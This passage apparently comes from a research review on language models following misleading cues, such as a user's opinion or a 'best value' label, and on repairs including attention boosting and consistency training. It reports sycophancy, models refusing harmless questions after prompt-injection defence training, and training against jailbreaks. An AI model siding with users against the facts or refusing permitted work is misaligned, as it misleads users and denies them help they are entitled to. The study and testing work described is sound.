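The benefit of reasoning depends partly on what else is in the prompt. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points when the prompt contained no extra information, and by about 9 when it contained irrelevant information. With misleading information, the gain was only 2 or 3 points, and a Hunyuan model sometimes did worse with reasoning than without. Reasoning made little difference in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), where four models judged the trustworthiness of sources partly by how methodical the sources sounded and did not notice when the numbers made no sense.

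The harm is clearest on very easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget grew. When the researchers framed the question as a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distracting statements. The researchers suggest that these additions made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 focused on the simple question.

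Long traces may also be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. With five distractors in the fruit questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest answers to the same questions. There was no such fall when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also reports that longer reasoning lowers accuracy when distractors are present, but it compared answers by their natural length, so confusion may explain that result too.

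These results suggest that reasoning helps most when the right answer takes several steps and the extra text doesn't suggest a different answer. It is more likely to hurt performance when the right answer is obvious but the prompt resembles a harder, familiar problem or contains a plausible argument for something else. This is only a tendency, because reasoning also helped models resist persuasion and had mixed effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A tester should therefore run both the conflict item and the capability control with reasoning on and off.

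### How to read a trace

A trace that states the wrong task is good evidence of substitution, because a model acting on "permanently infertile" would have little reason to write "temporarily infertile". The Qwen3-32B results show that correctly restating the instruction is weak evidence of following it. In both cases, the tester also needs the model's answer to a conflict item.

In the rice example, the instruction asks for the lowest price per kilogram. Bag B has the lowest, but bag C is labelled "best value". If the model restates the instruction correctly in its trace but answers C, the restatement doesn't show that it followed the instruction, and the tester should check whether it made an arithmetic error or followed the label. If the model instead writes that it is looking for the bag marked "best value" and answers C, it probably replaced the price comparison with a search for the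 label. If the label were on B, the model could reach the right answer with either trace, and the tester would learn much less.

A trace can also include readings that the model later rejects, so one wrong sentence in the middle doesn't show that the error affected the answer. A tester who can edit the trace can check this directly by correcting the sentence, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. If the answer changes from C to B in repeated runs, but stays at C when the tester restarts from the same place without the correction, the wrong sentence helped produce the original answer.

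## Reducing reliance on cues and checking that the repair worked

When a test shows that a model follows a cue, there are three possible repairs, in increasing order of effort: rewording the prompt, strengthening the instruction while the model runs, and training the model further. Each can cause damage that a test with only wrong cues would not detect.

### Rewording the prompt

The simplest repair is to remove the cue. In the rice example, that means deleting the "best value" label before the list reaches the model. When the cue is the user's own opinion, the user can leave it out and ask "What do you think the answer is?", the neutral version in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). That paper also cites a finding that first-person opinions sway models more than third-person ones, so if the opinion has to stay, attributing it to someone else may help.

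Rewording text to remove cues works only for cues that someone has found, and it discards any useful information they carried. The new wording can also contain a cue of its own, as the neutral label "A" can in strategic games.

Telling the model to ignore the cue takes just as little effort but is less reliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) told models not to be sycophantic (siding with the user regardless of the facts) and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This reduced sycophancy in some models and increased it in others. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best but were still partly swayed.

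Such warnings can also make answers worse when the prompt contains no cue. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took debiasing prompts from earlier studies and tested them on questions with two options. When the questions contained no cue, the debiasing prompts lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Guessing would give 50%, so the prompts may have disrupted the format of the answers as well as the reasoning.

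### Why a prompt's influence fades

In a long output, the instruction can lose influence simply because of the amount of text that follows it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same text. Any difference between the internal states along that text must come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$.

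The main cause is dilution. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens would receive the share

$$\frac{P}{P+t}.$$

A 30-token prompt makes up 50% of the text after 30 more tokens and 3% after 970. Dilution alone would eventually give $\alpha = 1$. In trained models, $\alpha$ was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.65, ten times as much text reduces the difference to less than a quarter of its previous size. Later tokens also pass on information from the prompt, which can slow the decay.

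Xiang proves that, under certain conditions on the architecture, the difference eventually shrinks almost as fast as $1/t$. The bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths tested, so the evidence for fading at those lengths comes from the measurements.

A prompt can still have a lasting effect through the text the model writes in response. If the first sentences are in French, those sentences can lead the model to continue in French even when the instruction has little direct influence.

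### Boosting attention to the instruction

To counter the dilution, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens:

$$s \log \frac{n}{P},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $s$ sets the strength. Adding $c$ to a score multiplies that token's weight by $e^c$ relative to the others. When the text is 100 times as long as the prompt, the boost multiplies the prompt's relative weight by 100 at $s = 1$ and by 10 at $s = 0.5$.

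The boost at $s = 0.5$ raised the share of samples fully in French from 31% to 94% when Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, was told to answer only in French and its outputs were 2,048 tokens long. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant bonus of the same average size worked as well on the larger model, so the benefit seems to come from the extra attention, not from matching the boost to the dilution.

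With a boost, the larger model also wrote about its instruction more often. The share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced the model to write to a fixed length, and much of this text was filler after the story had ended. In eight-turn conversations with natural endings, the extra text about the instruction appeared mostly in the first reply. The gains were also smaller in these conversations, with 78% staying in French throughout without a boost and 84% to 91% with one. With only 32 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

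Boosting the prompt also makes a model worse at predicting text that has little to do with the prompt. In Xiang's test on Pythia-160m, another small model, perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) rose by 2.6% at $s = 0.5$ and by 16.1% at $s = 1$. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head raised perplexity by at least 140%.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant bonus $B$ to the instruction alone, in every layer and head. If the instruction had a share $p$ of the attention, its new share is

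$$p' = \frac{p\,e^B}{p\,e^B + 1 - p}.$$

An instruction that starts with 10% of the attention gets 45% at $B = 2$ and 94% at $B = 5$. The latter leaves only 6% for everything else, including the weights and prices in the rice example. Guardieiro and colleagues predict this failure from a simplified model of attention in which the instruction competes with the rest of the prompt. On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, their method matched or beat ordinary prompting, steering and two earlier ways of redirecting attention. One of those two, which forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction, gave answers that were less relevant to the question.

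Many of the 15 tasks check whether the output has a requested quality, such as an emotion or a persona, so they don't show that a boost would stop a model from choosing the bag with the "best value" label. A boost also can't help if the cue is part of the instruction, because it strengthens the cue along with the rest of the instruction.

### Making the cue useless in training

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train models to rate image quality. The prompts contained cues such as a numerical hint. Models trained with a cue that predicted human ratings did better on test images where the cue still predicted them, but worse than control models when the researchers reversed that relationship. Training with a cue unrelated to the ratings largely removed the model's original sensitivity to it.

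Wang and colleagues applied the same principle to claims such as "90% of people choose X". In training, the claim was right half the time. The model earned a reward for correct answers, with a bonus for resisting a wrong claim and a penalty for following one, but no bonus for agreeing with a right one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the validation questions changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
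| No claim | 66% | 81% |
| Right claim | 71% | 78% |
| Wrong claim | 63% | 69% |

On separate test questions with wrong claims, accuracy rose from 70% to 83%. Accuracy with right claims held steady but was no longer higher than with no claim. The gap between right and wrong claims did not shrink, so the validation gains seem to come mostly from the model answering better in general.

### Four kinds of consistency training

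Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced one version and reported that training on one cue also reduced the biased reasoning caused by eight others. The method needs a copy of the prompt without the cue, but some cues can't be removed. For example, answer options have to appear in some order, so order can't be removed as a cue.

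Gupta and colleagues compared four methods on the same data:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) gives the model a prompt with the cue and trains it to write the answer it gave without the cue.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the internal states on the cued prompt towards those on the uncued one.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same with each head's attention over the question.
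- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) samples many answers with and without the cue, and rewards the model for giving the cued letter about equally often in both.

An earlier comparison, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), found that BCT protected better than ACT against attempts to get around a model's refusals, but ACT barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

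Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each came with a suggested answer before the question, such as "I believe the answer is B", and 80% of the suggestions were wrong. They measured two rates:

- *Harmful-cue following* is the share of questions answered correctly without a cue on which a cue to a wrong option makes the model choose that option.
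- *Helpful-cue following* is the share of questions answered wrongly without a cue on which a cue to the correct option makes the model choose it.

A selective repair would lower the first rate and mostly preserve the second. The next table shows how often models follow harmful cues on new questions, for the suggested answer and for five cue types absent from the training data, such as a planted earlier answer or an argument for a wrong option.

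| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cue types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cue types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method reduced the effect of the cue used in training, but the benefit carried over only partly to new types of cue. There was also some harm that doesn't show in the averages. After BCT, Llama followed the argument for a wrong option 74% of the time, up from 51%.

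### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

To compare right and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. With ACT, Llama followed the correct suggestion 18% of the time, down from 66%, and the wrong one 15% of the time, down from 57%. Across all methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points, so the training had made the models discount suggestions in general.

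This happens because a model satisfies all four training objectives by ignoring the cue. Even when the suggestion was right, BCT trained Gemma to reproduce an answer different from the suggestion in 144 of 239 cases.

How much this matters depends on how often suggestions are right. Suppose Llama answers 55% of questions correctly by itself, and that a right suggestion never spoils a right answer. For suggestions placed before the options, the published rates then imply roughly the following accuracy:

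| Share of suggestions that are right | Original Llama | After ACT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% | 61% |

The model is equally accurate with and without the repair when a little under half of the suggestions are right. If the instruction is to judge independently, as in marking an exam, ignoring suggestions may be what the user wants. In a conversation with someone who is usually right, the repair makes the model less accurate.

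### The repair weakens when the cue moves

Gupta and colleagues then put the same suggestions in four places. The table shows the share of harmful-cue following that each method removed.

| | Before the question (as in training) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
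| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

The negative values mean that Llama followed wrong cues more often after BCT than before. Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after, so the greater initial strength of cues near the end doesn't explain the pattern. New phrasings made little difference for cues placed before the options, so position seems to matter more than wording.

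### The same heads carry the remaining errors

After consistency training, patching the reader and writer heads with their values from the uncued prompt still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

In ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in layers before those heads. Copying one block of attention layers from a trained model into the original reproduced 49% to 73% of the repair for either of the two blocks before the heads, and at most 8% for the block after them. The training seems to weaken the signal that reaches the heads without removing the route, which would also explain why other cues can still affect the model through it. This experiment could not test RMCT because RMCT also changes other weights.

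Later training can also bring the behaviour back. After 125 steps of ordinary instruction training, the ACT version of Llama followed the trained cue 43% of the time, up from 24%. The original model's rate also rose, from 56% to 70%, so a general effect of that training may explain much of the increase. Testers should repeat the checks after any further fine-tuning.

### Failed attempts at selectivity

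A right suggestion and a wrong one can look identical in the prompt, so a model can only tell them apart by what it knows about the question. One sensible policy would be to use suggestions when unsure and resist them when confident. Gupta and colleagues tried to teach BCT something like this by choosing its target answers $a$ with probability

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,L(a),$$

where $p_0(a)$ is the model's probability without the cue. For the suggested option, $L$ is $r$, the assumed chance that a suggestion is right, and for each other option it is $(1-r)/(K-1)$, with $K$ options. With four options and $r = 0.8$, a suggested answer that the model had given a probability of 10% becomes the target 57% of the time.

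This did not make the repair selective. On Gemma, helpful-cue following fell by 1.45 times as many points as harmful-cue following, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary BCT. The researchers defined a selective repair as one with a ratio of at most 0.5. A second version used the answer key to keep the model's correct answers, correct wrong ones when the suggestion was right, and drop the rest. Its ratio was 1.06. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

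Varying the cue's position in training was more useful. On Gemma, it removed 93% of harmful-cue following when the cue was at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. It also helped on Llama with the cue at the end, but when the cue came before the question, the reduction fell from 72% to 38%. This version was still unselective, and it lowered Gemma's accuracy on prompts without a cue from 45% to 37%.

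A control experiment shows that a tester could easily credit the wrong part of the training for a drop in cue following. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers, with no cue in the prompts, achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. On Llama, the same control increased cue following.

All these results come from two small models that gave a letter as their answer without reasoning first. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing, so the methods may rank differently on those models.

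### Scoring mistakes that look like effects

Gupta and colleagues found several ways in which scoring had distorted their own early results.

Llama often answers "(B)", and its first token can combine the bracket with the letter. A scoring program that looked only for a plain letter in the first token disagreed with the written answer on 7% of prompts for the original model and 20% after BCT. This mismatch made BCT appear to make the model follow new types of cue more often. The tester should score the written answer, or check for every model that the first-token score agrees with it.

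A model that always answers D will never follow a cue to A, B or C, even if it hasn't learned to resist cues. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. Giving the original Gemma similar letter preferences would by itself reduce how often it follows harmful cues from 50% to 34%. With a stricter count that allowed for this preference, RMCT removed only 10% of the effect at the end of the prompt, not 38%.

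When a prompt contained worked examples, the models often answered those again before the actual question. The program recorded the first answer it found, so in these cases it recorded the answer to an example instead of the answer to the question.

A tester should also check the exact version of the model that people will use. Merging the newly trained weights into the original low-precision ones changed the results of 48 out of 51 models by more than the researchers' tolerance.

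### New shortcuts from defensive training

Training against a pattern can turn the pattern into a cue for refusal. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied models fine-tuned to reject malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. In the training data, such instructions often come late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in each prompt and counted refusals of each. These are the results on MMLU with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign:

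| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6% | 90% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 90% |

A tester who used only one question per prompt would have missed nearly all of this.

The evidence about single words is weaker. According to the abstract, one word common in attacks can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from a separate prompt filter, not from a fine-tuned model. The filter rejected 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58% of harmless prompts with such words. When the researchers removed the words from the second set, the filter still rejected 48%, so most of the gap came from other differences between the sets. Among the fine-tuned models, refusals on prompts with these words rose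 by at most about 12 points over the undefended model, and in one case they fell.

Average accuracy on three reasoning tests also fell, from 32% to 13% for Llama 3 with StruQ. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to topics missing from the defence data. They did not test familiar topics for comparison, so general damage to the model could also explain it. They suggest adding harmless training examples that look like attacks, which would make resembling an attack a less reliable guide to when to refuse.

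### An acceptance checklist

A tester should run the original and repaired models on the same items, with the same reasoning setting, and compare their written answers. Tests on new cue types must use kinds of cue that did not appear in training. One earlier evaluation reported almost no cue following on "held-out" items, but only the questions were new, and the cues were phrased as they had been in training.

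The last column applies the list to Llama after ACT. A tester who ran only the first and last checks might have accepted it.

| Check | What the repaired model should do | Llama after ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues | Follow them much less often | 38% to 3% before the question |
| Correct cues | Lose at most half as many points of helpful-cue following as of harmful-cue following, if users' suggestions are meant to count | Fails: correct suggestions lose about as much influence as wrong ones |
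| New positions | Keep most of the improvement wherever the cue appears | Fails: 64% to 59% at the end of the prompt |
| New cue types | Improve on each type, not just on average | Partial: 42% to 33% on average |
| No cues | Keep its accuracy, and answer harmless prompts that resemble the pattern it was trained against | Accuracy stays at 55%; refusals not tested |
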